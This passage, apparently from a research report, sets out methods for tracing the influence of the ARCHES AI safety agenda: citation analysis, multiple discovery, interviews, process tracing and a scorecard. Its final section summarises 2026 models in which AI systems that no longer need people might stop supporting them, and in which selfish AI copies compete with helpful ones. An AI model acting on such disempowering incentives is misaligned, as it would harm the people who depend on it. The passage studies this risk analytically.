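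A wider definition excludes more papers. Allan Dafoe, the first author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, gave editorial feedback on ARCHES, and Shah, the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, was one of the eighteen people Critch talked with. Neither is citing his own work, but both knew Critch's thinking before the report came out. Without their papers and Krueger's, seven of the ten works remain, but only one of the three coded passages, which is in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. A tracer should report the count under each definition, since it isn't obvious who should count as a colleague.

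Self-citations can also be missing where one would expect them. The 2022 paper on institution designs is the clearest later work on Direction 12, yet it does not cite ARCHES. One sentence citing ARCHES would have raised the report's citation count by one without changing the research.

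## Telling influence from independent convergence

Critch and Krueger's own projects are fairly easy to trace because their earlier papers carry their names. Most work that resembles an ARCHES direction comes from other people, and the resemblance could have several explanations. Suppose that in 2022 a team publishes a test of whether a hospital committee's AI assistant keeps the committee's discussions private, the subject of Direction 21. The team may have got the idea from ARCHES, the team and Critch may both have got it from a common source, such as a 2018 talk they attended, or the team may have come to it separately because the hospital's lawyers asked for it.

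Two projects can converge independently because they drew on a common source or because they started separately, and the evidence differs. People who share a source often share acquaintances, references and phrases, so one group's work can look copied from the other's when it isn't. A project that began separately, with the hospital's lawyers, would probably have none of these links.

### Multiple discovery

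Scientists often make similar discoveries without knowing of one another's work. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called these discoveries "multiples" and wrote that the historical record holds thousands of them. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 in 1922. The usual explanation is that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are paying attention to a problem, someone will solve it, and often several people will. This explanation is also a multiple, and Merton's partial list of people who had arrived at it includes Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein.

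*Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about Merton's work, quotes an even stronger claim he had made in 1961. He held that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, and that those made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. The post gives the example of Henry Cavendish. Many of his discoveries were unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again.

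If Merton was right, independent convergence is the natural first guess when later work matches an ARCHES direction. It may be an even better guess for directions than for discoveries, because a direction is easier to match. Two groups may both recommend research on cooperation between AI systems and agree on little else, whereas two chemists who isolate the same element have to agree on a great deal.

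But multiples don't prove that every idea would have turned up anyway. Merton pointed out that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If funders cut the number of people working on a problem, the discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a while. Interpretability had so many researchers by 2020 that it would very probably have grown without ARCHES, but we can't assume the same about committee privacy.

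Repeating an idea can still be useful. Scientists often overlook a new idea when it first appears, and Merton argued that independent repetitions make it more likely that others will notice. ARCHES could have helped a research direction in this way even if others had proposed it first. A doctoral student might ignore a suggestion in one agenda but act on it after seeing it in three. If ARCHES was one of the three, it would deserve part of the credit, though it would be hard to say how much.

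### Obliteration by incorporation

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton also described how ideas, methods and findings can become so widely accepted that scientists stop naming their sources. He called this "obliteration by incorporation". He thought many of these debts only seem unacknowledged, because well-informed colleagues still recognize where the ideas came from.

Meng and colleagues measured this in a study of hidden citations in physics. One of their examples is Einstein's 1915 work on general relativity, which papers about relativity now rarely cite. Across their physics topics, the probability that a paper using an idea's name also cited the original work fell by about 20 percent over 20 years. That probability didn't depend on how many citations the topic had, but it was much lower for topics that people mentioned often, because people felt less need to cite anyone for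 an idea once its name was familiar.

A missing citation doesn't show whether ARCHES influenced a paper. A paper on committee privacy might not cite ARCHES because its authors had never heard of the report, or because the idea had become so familiar that nobody remembered where it started.

A determined supporter of ARCHES could use obliteration to explain away every missing citation. One check is to look at the earliest papers on a topic. Obliteration happens only after a period in which people connect the idea with its source, so some of those papers should cite ARCHES, or cite something that does. If the first ten papers on committee privacy show no connection with ARCHES, obliteration is a poor explanation for why the eleventh doesn't cite it.

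The age of ARCHES doesn't show whether its ideas have become familiar enough for papers to use them without citation. Six years is short compared with the century since general relativity, but Meng and colleagues also found hidden citations to recent work, such as the 2016 discovery of gravitational waves. That discovery was one of the most famous results in physics, though, and an ordinary research direction would probably need much longer to become common knowledge.

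### Four tests

The simplest test is to look for earlier work. If several groups were already pursuing a question before 30 May 2020, the published report can't have started that line of research. It could still have brought in new people or changed what the existing groups worked on, so this test can rule out ARCHES as the origin of a line of research but not as the reason for a particular paper. The search should be for the specific question, because nearly every topic in AI has a predecessor.

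Dated drafts give a more precise answer about a single project. An idea in a 2019 draft can't have come from the published version of a 2020 report. Grant applications, workshop submissions and a preprint's version history can serve the same purpose. But a draft is evidence only about the ideas it contains, and ideas added later may have come from anywhere. A draft also can't rule out private influence, because a report may circulate for months or years before publication.

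Authors also have a reason to date their work early. Merton noticed that scientists who supposedly didn't care about being first often cared a lot. For example, a biography of the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot approvingly quotes a eulogy that says he never thought of claiming priority, but about thirty pages later it describes him insisting that he was the first to recognize a form of goitre. Most dates on title pages are probably accurate, but a saved file or an email is therefore better evidence.

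Distinctive vocabulary, by contrast, can rule out a completely separate origin. If a paper on power grids calls a system "prepotent" and means that nobody could stop or reverse its effects, the shared term is unlikely to be a coincidence. The searcher has to confirm that the word was new in this sense when ARCHES used it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) describes measures based on the same principle, which count a paper as novel if it introduces keywords or concepts absent from earlier work.

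The absence of such words is much weaker evidence. Meng and colleagues found that for 78.8 percent of the 880 papers behind their physics topics, neither the title nor the abstract contains the phrase experts now connect with the paper. Usually someone else named the idea, so a search for only the words coined in ARCHES could miss an idea that spread under a later name. Even a clear match is evidence only of framing influence, perhaps through the podcast.

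The last test compares growth. Suppose researchers published 40 papers a year on some direction before ARCHES and 100 a year a few years later (all the numbers in this example are invented). It would be tempting to credit ARCHES with the 60 extra papers. But suppose that papers on a similar topic, which ARCHES doesn't mention, rose from 50 to 120 a year over the same period:

Direction: 100 / 40 = 2.5 times

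Comparison topic: 120 / 50 = 2.4 times

If the direction had grown only as fast as the comparison topic, it would have reached 96 papers a year (40 × 2.4). That growth would account for 56 of the 60 extra papers a year, leaving four that ARCHES might explain.

Even those four could easily be due to chance. The direction grew 1.04 times as fast as the comparison topic (2.5 / 2.4), but with so few papers, a rough 95 percent interval for this ratio runs from 0.64 to 1.71, so the direction may have grown much more slowly or much faster than the other topic. Ten times as many papers would narrow the interval to between 0.89 and 1.22. The comparison can rule out a very large effect, but it would miss the effect of a report that inspired four good papers.

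The result also depends heavily on the comparison topic, which should have grown at about the same rate as the direction before 2020 and should attract similar commercial interest. It shouldn't be another ARCHES direction, because if the report had boosted both equally, the comparison would hide the effect. The searcher should choose the topic before looking at the later numbers, since it is easy to find a slow-growing one that makes any direction look successful.

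### How *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* began

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* is a good case for these tests because it seems at first to show influence. It cites ARCHES and overlaps with several of its directions, and in the acknowledgments Allan Dafoe and his co-authors thank Critch, among others, for valuable input and discussion.

The dates make it much harder to believe that the published report prompted the project.

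| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | First draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* |
| 30 May 2020 | CHAI announces ARCHES |
| 4 June 2020 | A statement for a workshop on cooperative AI starts to circulate among possible co-organizers |
| 11 June 2020 | Date on the title page of ARCHES |
| 1 September 2020 | The workshop statement appears online |
| 15 December 2020 | Date of the current draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* |

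The first draft predates the announcement of ARCHES by about nine months. The statement for the workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, began to circulate five days after the announcement. The statement already contains most of the later paper's structure. It proposes to organize research around understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and devising bargains and institutions. It also warns that skills learned for cooperation could help agents exclude or coerce others.

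Five days would have been enough to read ARCHES and add a sentence to the statement, but hardly enough to plan a research field. This evidence is slightly incomplete, however, because the paper reprints the statement as it appeared in September, and the organizers may have revised it over the summer. The title page also gives the date of the first draft but doesn't describe its contents, so in August 2019 the draft could have been a complete argument or a few pages of notes.

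The paper's stated reasons for the project are quite different from those in ARCHES. Seven of its eight authors worked at DeepMind, and most had a background in multi-agent research. They thought AI research had concentrated too much on games like chess and Go, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. To check this, they used keywords to sort multi-agent papers by type of game and looked at which papers each field cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10 to 15 percent of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on games of pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics and 4 percent in other multi-agent research.

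The two agendas also mean different things by cooperation. Critch and Krueger introduce Direction 13, on coordination among AI systems, with a group of systems that serve a single goal. Dafoe and his co-authors consider that case too narrow. They want more research on agents whose interests partly conflict, because those agents face problems of trust and commitment. They also take each agent's preferences as given and largely leave the problem of aligning a machine with its user to others. In their abstract, introduction and workshop statement, they use their own terms, not "prepotence" or the labels of the delegation taxonomy.

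The footnote that cites ARCHES also mentions a third agenda, a paper on AI and cooperation from the Computing Community Consortium, an American organization for computing research, and describes its motivation as similar. The footnote dates that paper to November 2020, but the reference list says November 2019, so any dates that matter are worth checking against the original. With either date, three agendas on related themes appeared within about a year, which looks a lot like one of Merton's multiples.

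There is also a case for influence, based on personal contact. Dafoe gave editorial feedback on ARCHES, so he must have seen at least part of it before it came out. Five other people appear in the acknowledgments of both documents: Nick Bostrom, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Owain Evans, Toby Ord and Rohin Shah. Critch was probably working on ARCHES by mid-2018, a year before Dafoe's first draft, so an early version or a long conversation could have influenced that draft.

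*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* does contain one idea that resembles something Critch often argued. It calls the relation between a person and a machine "vertical", because the person's wishes take priority, and treats aligning that machine as a vertical problem. It calls problems between several people or organizations, each with wishes that count, "horizontal", and says alignment research gives them too little attention. Critch's complaint that the field concentrated on one human and one system is very close to this. But an expert on multiple agents could easily have reached the same view without him.

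Dafoe's project may also have influenced ARCHES. If he read the report in early 2020, his project was already several months old, and his feedback could have brought some of the project's ideas into the report. The acknowledgments don't say when he read it. ARCHES could have influenced his first draft if he gave feedback before August 2019, but that is less likely if he gave it afterwards.

On balance, independent convergence is the best label for the project as a whole. The published report can't have started it, and the project's team had good reasons of their own to pursue it. But the two groups shared so many people that their ideas probably didn't develop in complete isolation. The ideas seem more likely to have had a common source, possibly years of unrecorded conversation, than to have started separately.

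### Directions 1 and 6 had long histories

Critch and Krueger say that researchers were already working on Direction 1, transparency and explainability, so nobody needs to find an old draft or ask who talked to whom. The results they list include tools from 2015 and 2017 for visualizing what happens inside a neural network, and a 2016 method that explains a single decision by finding the few inputs that affected it most. They also cite a 2004 paper on explanations for AI systems, published sixteen years before their report.

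Even the more specific advice in the entry had a predecessor. Critch and Krueger warn that an AI system may give a convincing explanation that doesn't match how it reached its decision, and they ask for research on explanations that do match. They took this problem from a 2016 paper on explaining image classification in ordinary language, which had already suggested that future models could look deeper into the network. Someone who worked on faithful explanations in 2022 could have started from that paper without seeing ARCHES.

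Direction 6, preference learning, goes back even further. Critch and Krueger cite a 1964 paper for one method in the entry, working out what people want from what they do. They also cite a 2006 review of the mathematics of preference learning and several papers from the 2010s about robots that learn a person's goal while helping to achieve it.

Direction 6 also had a competing agenda. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues proposed that AI systems should learn their goals from human feedback and then pursue them. Critch and Krueger say that this corresponds closely to Direction 6, and they add a request to concentrate on methods that might still work for prepotent or nearly prepotent systems. But Leike and colleagues had also argued that a solution has to keep working as AI systems improve. When a later paper makes this point, the idea could have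 come from either agenda or from neither.

The influence of ARCHES on such crowded directions would be easiest to recognize if later work shared an unusual detail with it. For Direction 1, for example, ARCHES suggests having people judge a few of an AI system's explanations and using software that tracks the state of a conversation to judge many more. If a team had built exactly this in 2021, ARCHES would be a serious candidate for the source, even without a citation, whereas a new method for visualizing neurons would be almost no evidence of influence.

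### How much should a citation change the estimate?

A short calculation shows how to combine the evidence from a citation with what we already know about a research direction. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for ARCHES.

Suppose that 100 later works match some direction in ARCHES, and that ARCHES influenced 20 of them while the other 80 are convergence. "Influence" here means direction-level uptake. Suppose also that the probability of citing ARCHES is 0.6 for an influenced work and 0.2 for a convergent one, perhaps because its authors wanted to list related agendas.

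| | Cites ARCHES | Doesn't cite it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Convergence | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Of the 28 works that cite ARCHES, 12 (43 percent) were influenced by it, compared with 8 of the 72 (11 percent) that don't cite it. A citation therefore raises the probability of influence from 20 percent, the rate across all 100 works, to 43 percent, but convergence is still slightly more likely.

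The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

With a citation: (1/4) × (0.6/0.2) = 3/4, or 43 percent

Without a citation: (1/4) × (0.4/0.8) = 1/8, or 11 percent

This form makes it easy to try other assumptions. If obliteration or citations to later summaries cut the probability that an influenced work cites ARCHES from 0.6 to 0.3, a missing citation would be almost worthless as evidence against influence, lowering the probability of influence only from 20 percent to about 18 percent.

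The starting odds matter at least as much. Many people had other reasons to work on interpretability, so odds of 1 to 99 might be fairer for a paper on Direction 1. With the original citation probabilities, a citation would then raise the probability of influence from 1 percent to about 3 percent.

Researchers who know Critch are likely to cite him whether or not he influenced them, so the probability of a citation under convergence might also be 0.6. The ratio would then be 1, and the citation would not help distinguish influence from convergence. This may be roughly true of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. The published report cannot have prompted any idea that was already in that paper's August 2019 draft, even if the paper later cited the report.

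## Interviewing researchers about where their projects came from

Dates, vocabulary and citations can rule out some explanations for a project, but they seldom show why a researcher chose it. The researcher may remember, so an interview could reveal an uncited influence from ARCHES. The survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues couldn't, because it covered only works that authors had already cited.

A web search turned up no interview study of ARCHES's influence, though a funder might have done one privately. Two series of interviews with AI safety researchers come fairly close. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) used a standard list of questions about when human-level AI might arrive, how it could cause a catastrophe and what the safety community should do. In the other series, the research group AI Impacts asked mostly about the evidence for existential risk. Participants in either series could have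 mentioned ARCHES, but these questions would not have led them to explain how a particular project began.

### Whom to interview

Authors who cite ARCHES are the easiest to find, and an interviewer can ask them whether the report actually influenced their work. But to find influence that citations miss, the interviewer has to talk mainly to people who work on a matching topic and don't cite the report. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, used a method that would help find these people. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, chose example papers for each, and invited mainly the researchers who wrote those papers. For ARCHES, the interviewer could choose example papers for a direction and remove any that cite the report.

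Supervisors and funders may know things that authors don't. A supervisor may remember finding a student's topic in ARCHES, and a funder may remember a proposal on committee privacy that never became a paper.

The interviewer should talk to supervisors and students separately, because both may claim too much credit. *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (Hollins, Lange and colleagues, 2016) describes 1979 studies in which Ross and Sicoly asked people to judge their share of joint work, including a supervisor's and a student's input to a thesis. People generally gave themselves most of the credit, and the two shares often added up to more than 100%.

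### The order of the questions

The interview should move from the most open question to the most specific:

1. How did the project begin? The researcher tells the whole story, and the interviewer interrupts only to ask for dates.
2. What were the sources? The interviewer asks what the researcher was reading, who made suggestions, which other topics were possible and what funders wanted at the time.
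3. Had the researcher come across ARCHES? If so, when, and was it through the report, the podcast, a summary, Critch's follow-up post or a conversation?
4. What would the researcher have worked on without ARCHES? Would someone else have suggested the same project?

If the interviewer names ARCHES at the start, the answers to the first two questions lose most of their value. The researcher will know what the study is about and may search for a connection to the report, or give it some credit out of politeness.

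A 2020 survey by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy illustrates the problem. It covered 217 people who did, or were interested in, work that Open Philanthropy considered important for the long-term future. They first described in their own words what had most increased the good they expected to do. Later they saw a list of 34 organizations, written works and discussion groups, and rated how each had affected them. Open Philanthropy ranked 13th or 15th on the measures based on the open questions, but first or second on those based on the list.

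Part of that jump probably had other causes. Open Phil ran the survey and knew who had given each answer, and respondents may have credited it for funding other groups on the list. But the order of the questions seems to have mattered for other influences too. Local effective altruism groups fell from first or joint first to fourth or seventh. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one influence in the open section, then put a different one above it after seeing the list.

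The list may also remind people of real influences they had forgotten, so answers to the third question would still be useful. The study should report separately how many researchers mentioned ARCHES themselves and how many did so only when asked.

A control question could show how readily researchers credit an agenda for their projects. The interviewer would ask about several agendas, including one published after the project began. For example, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* appeared in 2021, so it can't have prompted a project that began in 2020. If many researchers with such projects say it did, their answers about ARCHES may be unreliable too.

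The invitation shouldn't mention ARCHES either. It can truthfully say the study is about how AI safety projects begin. At the end, the interviewer can explain the interest in ARCHES and let people withdraw their answers.

### How well do people remember the source of an idea?

*How scientists think* describes a year of observation in four leading molecular biology laboratories, where Dunbar recorded weekly meetings and interviewed the scientists before and after them. In 16 of the meetings, the scientists drew 99 analogies, for example to a similar gene in another organism. They used more than half of these to form a hypothesis or to design or fix an experiment. In the interviews afterwards, they rarely remembered the analogies and often could not recall the steps by which a concept had developed.

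Researchers can probably remember a document that changed their thesis topic more easily than a passing comparison in a meeting. But ARCHES might have contributed only one useful paragraph, which a researcher would have to remember for up to six years.

People also forget whose idea something was. In a classic experiment by Alan Brown and Dana Murphy, described on Southern Methodist University's blog, groups of four took turns naming things such as sports and musical instruments. Participants then had to write down the four ideas they had contributed in each category, and 75 percent of them claimed at least one that came from someone else. Having to give four answers probably encouraged guessing, so this figure may be too high for interviews, where people can say they don't remember.

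Hollins and colleagues let participants recall as many answers as they wished, and also looked for the opposite error, crediting one's own idea to someone else. In one experiment, 20 people took turns with a partner naming things in categories such as fruit and furniture. They later wrote their own answers in one column and their partner's in another. Of the answers they recalled after a day, they put 6.3 percent of their own and 9.4 percent of their partner's in the wrong column. After a week, the figures were 17.2 and 22.1 percent. The difference between own and partner's answers could have been due to chance, but the increase over the week was clear.

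In two other experiments, participants listed either their own answers or their partner's. The lists of partners' answers contained more misplaced items. This is another reason to avoid mentioning ARCHES in the early questions. Asking which ideas came from ARCHES is a bit like asking for the partner's list, so researchers might include ideas of their own.

Working on an idea for a long time may have the opposite effect. Hollins and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which people thought up solutions to health and environmental problems with a partner and then looked for ways to improve half of them. Participants more often claimed their partner's ideas as their own among those they had tried to improve, and more often credited their own ideas to their partner among the rest. A finished research project is an idea that someone has spent months or years improving, so a researcher could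 sincerely remember Direction 21 as their own idea.

These experiments can't be used to correct the interview results, because the rate of false claims varied between them and nobody has measured it for research agendas. *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), by Marsh and Bower, used word puzzles and found substantially more false claims than Brown and Murphy had. The rate also depended on the delay and on how thoroughly participants had processed the answers.

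### Process tracing

Because memory is unreliable, the interviewer needs a way to check each story. Process tracing, a method common in political science, tests a causal story about a particular case by looking for evidence that should exist if the story is true.

In an invented example, a researcher called Lena publishes a method in 2022 for shutting down the AI system that runs a water-treatment plant. Before it switches off, the system hands its tasks to human operators in an order they can manage. The work fits Direction 9, on shutdown and handoff, and Lena says she got the idea from the ARCHES entry in March 2021.

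A *hoop test* is one that a true account must pass but a false one may pass too. If Lena's account is right, nothing she wrote before March 2021 should contain the idea, so a proposal from November 2020 that describes the handover to the plant's operators would show that her account is wrong. If no earlier document mentions the handover, her account passes, but it would also pass if a plant engineer had given her the idea in April 2021.

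Only a true story is likely to pass a *smoking-gun test*. Lena might find an email from March 2021 in which she quotes the entry and asks her supervisor whether she can drop her thesis topic to try the idea on a water plant. Such an email would be hard to explain if ARCHES had played no part. Failing this kind of test weakens a story without eliminating it, according to BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods. If Lena finds no email, she may have asked her supervisor in the corridor.

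Bayes' rule makes the difference between the tests clearer. Start with a 20 percent probability of influence, as in the earlier calculation. Suppose that 98 percent of true stories and 50 percent of false ones pass the hoop test, and that an email like Lena's turns up for 30 percent of true stories and 1 percent of false ones. (These numbers are also invented.) Each test on its own would change the probability of influence as follows:

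| Test | If the story passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hoop: no earlier document contains the idea | 33% | 1% |
| Smoking gun: an email connects ARCHES to the change of topic | 88% | 15% |

Failing the hoop test nearly rules out Lena's account, while passing it adds only a little support. Passing the smoking-gun test nearly confirms her account, while failing it counts only a little against it.

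Each account of where a project came from needs its own test. Even if Lena had never read ARCHES, her supervisor could have read it and suggested the project. To test that account, the interviewer would have to find out whether the supervisor knew the report before suggesting the project.

Several kinds of documents can help with these tests:

- Proposals, including rejected ones, can help to date an idea. Applicants write them to persuade funders, however, so praise for ARCHES in a proposal is weaker evidence than the same praise in a private email.
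- Emails and chat messages can capture the moment when someone changed plans, if the researcher still has them and is willing to share them.
- Reading lists, such as a discussion group's schedule or the dates on which someone saved papers, can show that a researcher had ARCHES in time. They don't prove that the researcher read it.
- Notes from meetings can show who first raised an idea.

The interviewer should record the open account before asking for any of these. Otherwise people may look through their files first and fit the story to what they find.

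### Interviews in studies of research impact

Evaluators of health research often combine broad surveys with a few detailed interviews. In Catalonia, Adam and colleagues (2012) surveyed researchers, 99 of whom responded (71 percent), and interviewed 15 researchers and 8 decision-makers. In Britain, evaluators of public health research analysed data on 857 projects, then interviewed the scientists who led nine of them. Those nine cases showed kinds of impact that a count could easily miss, such as contributing to debates about what evidence is appropriate.

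Hanney et al. (2017) compared results across many programmes of health research. On average, 35 percent of projects had some reported impact on policy, but the figure for individual programmes ranged from 5 to 100 percent. For improvements in health or health services, the average was 27 percent and the range was 6 to 48 percent. Hanney et al. attribute the variation both to differences between the programmes and to how and when they were assessed. Even a careful study of ARCHES might therefore have produced a different figure if it had been done in 2023.

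Most of these assessments surveyed the principal investigators, the scientists in charge of the projects. They know their work well, but they have a reason to say that it mattered and may not know everyone who used it. The equivalent for ARCHES would be to ask Critch and Krueger what their report achieved. Interviewing the people it might have influenced is slower, but they have less of a stake in the answer.

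### The 2025 survey of research priorities

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to know which areas of research deserve more money. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

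O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance and tractability ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. The highest score, 21.25, went to research on forecasting which new abilities AI models will gain as they grow. Only three people had rated its importance and four its tractability, so its exact rank means little. The general pattern is more informative, with six of the top ten areas involving better tests for dangerous capabilities and every area in the category of interactions between AI agents ranking in the top 30 of the 105.

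Seven experts gave the security of multi-agent systems an average of 4.57 out of 5 for importance, but the ratings don't show where their interest came from. One expert may have read ARCHES, while another may have seen two trading programs set off each other's errors, and both could have given the topic a 5. So the ratings alone don't show that ARCHES succeeded, even though Critch had urged more work on such problems in 2020.

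Respondents also answered questions about obstacles to progress and missing topics, but none about how they had formed their views. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that future studies explore the reasoning behind the ratings. That would help, but a person with good reasons for a view may still have first read it in someone else's paper.

ARCHES might also have influenced the list of areas before anyone rated them. O'Brien and colleagues based the list mainly on a 2024 overview by Anwar and colleagues and revised it after talking to about 15 experts. They also thank Krueger in their acknowledgements. No one can tell from the ratings whether any item on the list goes back to ARCHES.

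### A feasible study of ARCHES

A small team could interview 75 people: 20 authors who cite ARCHES, 40 who work on a matching topic without citing it, and 15 supervisors and funders. The 40 should come from about four directions, because spreading them over all 29 would leave one or two people per direction. Directions 9 and 21 would be good choices, along with a crowded one such as Direction 1 for comparison.

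The largest group of interviewees should be researchers whose work doesn't cite ARCHES, because influence is probably rare among them. In the earlier invented example, ARCHES had influenced 8 of the 72 works that didn't cite it. At that rate, 20 interviews would have about a 10 percent chance of finding no influence, even if everyone had a perfect memory. If only half of the influenced researchers remembered it, that chance would rise to 32 percent, and it would take 40 interviews to bring it down to about 10 percent again.

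Recruitment would be the main practical difficulty. At O'Brien and colleagues' response rate of roughly 10 percent, the team would need to invite about 750 people to recruit 75. Open Phil got 217 responses to 242 invitations, even though its survey probably took around three hours. It offered $200 for each response and tried to have someone familiar to the recipient send the invitation. Some people may also have wanted to help a grant-maker. Paying 75 people the same amount would cost $15,000.

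Researchers may be easier to reach a second time, when the team needs a missing date or document. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 of 86 people replied when contacted after earlier interviews with AI researchers.

The sample should include projects that began several years after ARCHES. Open Phil noticed that people often took two to four years to become seriously involved after first hearing about its field's ideas. A student who read ARCHES in the summer of 2020 might not have started a related project until 2024.

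## Scoring a research direction from several kinds of evidence

After the interviews, the team will have stories and documents to compare with the citing passages, the authors' later papers and the dates of earlier work. The evidence will often conflict. One research direction may have hundreds of new papers and no sign that ARCHES prompted any of them, while another has a single project whose author remembers which page of ARCHES prompted it. A scorecard with separate entries keeps these cases distinct.

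### The scorecard

Each direction gets four entries:

- Activity is how much research anyone has done on the direction's question since ARCHES came out.
- Outside uptake is direction-level uptake by people with no connection to Critch or Krueger. Their students, their co-authors and everyone in the ARCHES acknowledgements count as connected.
- Author follow-through is what Critch, Krueger and those connected people did about the question themselves.
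- Convergence is evidence that the matching work would have happened without ARCHES.

| Score | Activity | Outside uptake | Author follow-through | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No work on the question | No outside work credits ARCHES for the direction, and no interview reveals a link | No work on the question or the concern behind it | No earlier work, and no other source for later work |
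| 1 | One or two works, or more from a single group | An outside work credits ARCHES for the direction, but only as background | Work on the same concern that leaves the question itself alone | Earlier work on the broad topic only |
| 2 | Three or more works, from at least two groups | ARCHES was a starting point for one outside project | Work on the question that continues an older project | Later work builds on sources other than ARCHES |
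| 3 | Dozens of works a year | ARCHES was a starting point for two or more unconnected groups, and dated documents confirm at least one case | Work on the question that began after ARCHES | Several groups were on the question before ARCHES, and later work builds on theirs |

A high convergence score weakens the case for ARCHES, so it works against the other three entries.

Any entry can also be "not known". A scorer should give a 0 only after a search that would probably have found something if it existed. If nobody has looked for papers on Direction 21, its activity is not known. If two people search under several names for committee privacy and find nothing, its activity is 0, and the card should give the date of the search. Scores above 0 are minimums, because a longer search may find more.

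Framing influence gets one score for the whole of ARCHES. A paper that borrows the concept of prepotence doesn't specifically advance Direction 3 or Direction 17, and entering it on every direction's card would count it 29 times. The score is 1 if outside authors repeat a concept from ARCHES, 2 if at least one outside work builds its argument on such a concept, and 3 if research papers from several unconnected groups do so.

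ARCHES gets a 2 because the terminology essay of October 2020 builds on its concepts. Two later citations in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) don't raise the score. The paper cites ARCHES and four other works for the point that AI systems can conflict even when each is aligned with its own user, and it also mentions that ARCHES frames catastrophic risks in terms of delegation. Its argument would stand without either citation, and one of its many co-authors, Michael Dennis, is among the eighteen people Critch thanks.

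### What Direction 29 asks for

Direction 29 needs a closer look before anyone can score it. Critch and Krueger want a more realistic theory of equilibria, in games and in populations, where some of the participants are human and the interaction doesn't destroy or replace them.

The starting point is program equilibrium, which Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own strategy. In a program equilibrium, each player has submitted a program, and neither would gain by replacing it after seeing the other's. This makes it a natural tool for asking whether a person will keep a job.

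Suppose a bakery employee, Maria, negotiates flour deliveries with a mill's AI system, and a program models how she makes decisions. Maria, the AI system and the program form a human-compatible equilibrium if two conditions hold. First, the program and the AI system are in a program equilibrium, so the bakery would gain nothing by sending a different program instead. Second, what happens when the program negotiates with the AI system predicts very well what happens when Maria does. Maria's position is then about as secure as the program's model of her is accurate.

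Critch and Krueger give three reasons why a game might have no such equilibrium. The person may be too slow, may make worse decisions than software, or may be unable to show others what they are thinking, as a computer can by producing a log. A game that pays only players who prove they are human is a trivial solution, and Critch and Krueger ask whether any other kind of game would make a person irreplaceable.

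Other entries in ARCHES contribute ideas to this one. Under Direction 5, on bounded rationality, ARCHES suggests limiting the computing power of the non-human participants so that people keep enough control. Under Direction 11, it suggests that deference to humans might count as a human-compatible equilibrium if it stayed stable while AI systems evolved and made copies of themselves.

### Who has worked on Direction 29

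A web search for the exact phrase "human-compatible equilibria" finds no other work that uses it. But researchers have worked on the question under other names, and two papers from November 2026 address a closely related one.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model two populations that affect each other's growth. Some copies of an AI system use resources to help people, so they have fewer left for making more copies. Others keep all their resources for themselves. Copies from one family share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them, and they then depend on people to restore them. If people mostly restore the helpful copies, helping acts as insurance against these failures.

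In the simplest version, people restore only helpful copies and the AI cannot restore itself. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in each generation, *c* the fraction of its growth that a copy gives up by helping, and *f* the fraction of copies that help. Apart from a constant, the family's long-run growth rate is

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*)

which is highest at *f* = *p*/*c* (or at 1, if *p* is larger than *c*). If failures come once in ten generations and helping takes a fifth of a copy's growth, selection favours families in which half the copies help. People also have to be good at telling the copies apart. With the same invented numbers, the favoured fraction falls to 39 percent if helpful copies get nine times as much restoration as selfish ones, and to zero if they get less than about 2.8 times as much.

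Lo and Zhao find that the incentive can also disappear as AI systems learn to restore themselves, and that even a lasting incentive may produce too little help for people to survive. Their subject is very close to the question about deference under Direction 11.

The other paper, Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), uses bargaining theory to model people and an AI dividing a stock of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without people. An AI that doesn't care about people gains only the remaining 1 − θ from their cooperation, so it will give up at most that share of the resources. Trade can therefore leave both sides better off only if people need less than that share to live as well as they did before AI. In Mohseni's formula, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need a fifth of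 them, so the arrangement can last only while the AI could produce less than 80 percent of its output alone. Once the AI doesn't need people and they cannot seriously harm or hinder it, they stay as well off as before only if it cares about them.

Neither paper cites ARCHES. Lo and Zhao extend an evolutionary model that Lo co-published in 2011, and they take their opening question from an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler. They also describe a 1991 essay that already treated artificial life as dependent on humans for reproduction, in a partnership that might not last. Mohseni draws on bargaining theory and on the biology of species that help each other.

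Both papers do cite *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger co-wrote, so an idea from ARCHES could have reached them through him. It could also have reached them through a language model. Lo and Zhao disclose that they used AI to prepare their paper, and Mohseni used Claude for tasks that included the literature review. A model trained on ARCHES could suggest an idea from it without naming the source, and then even a candid interview wouldn't reveal the connection.

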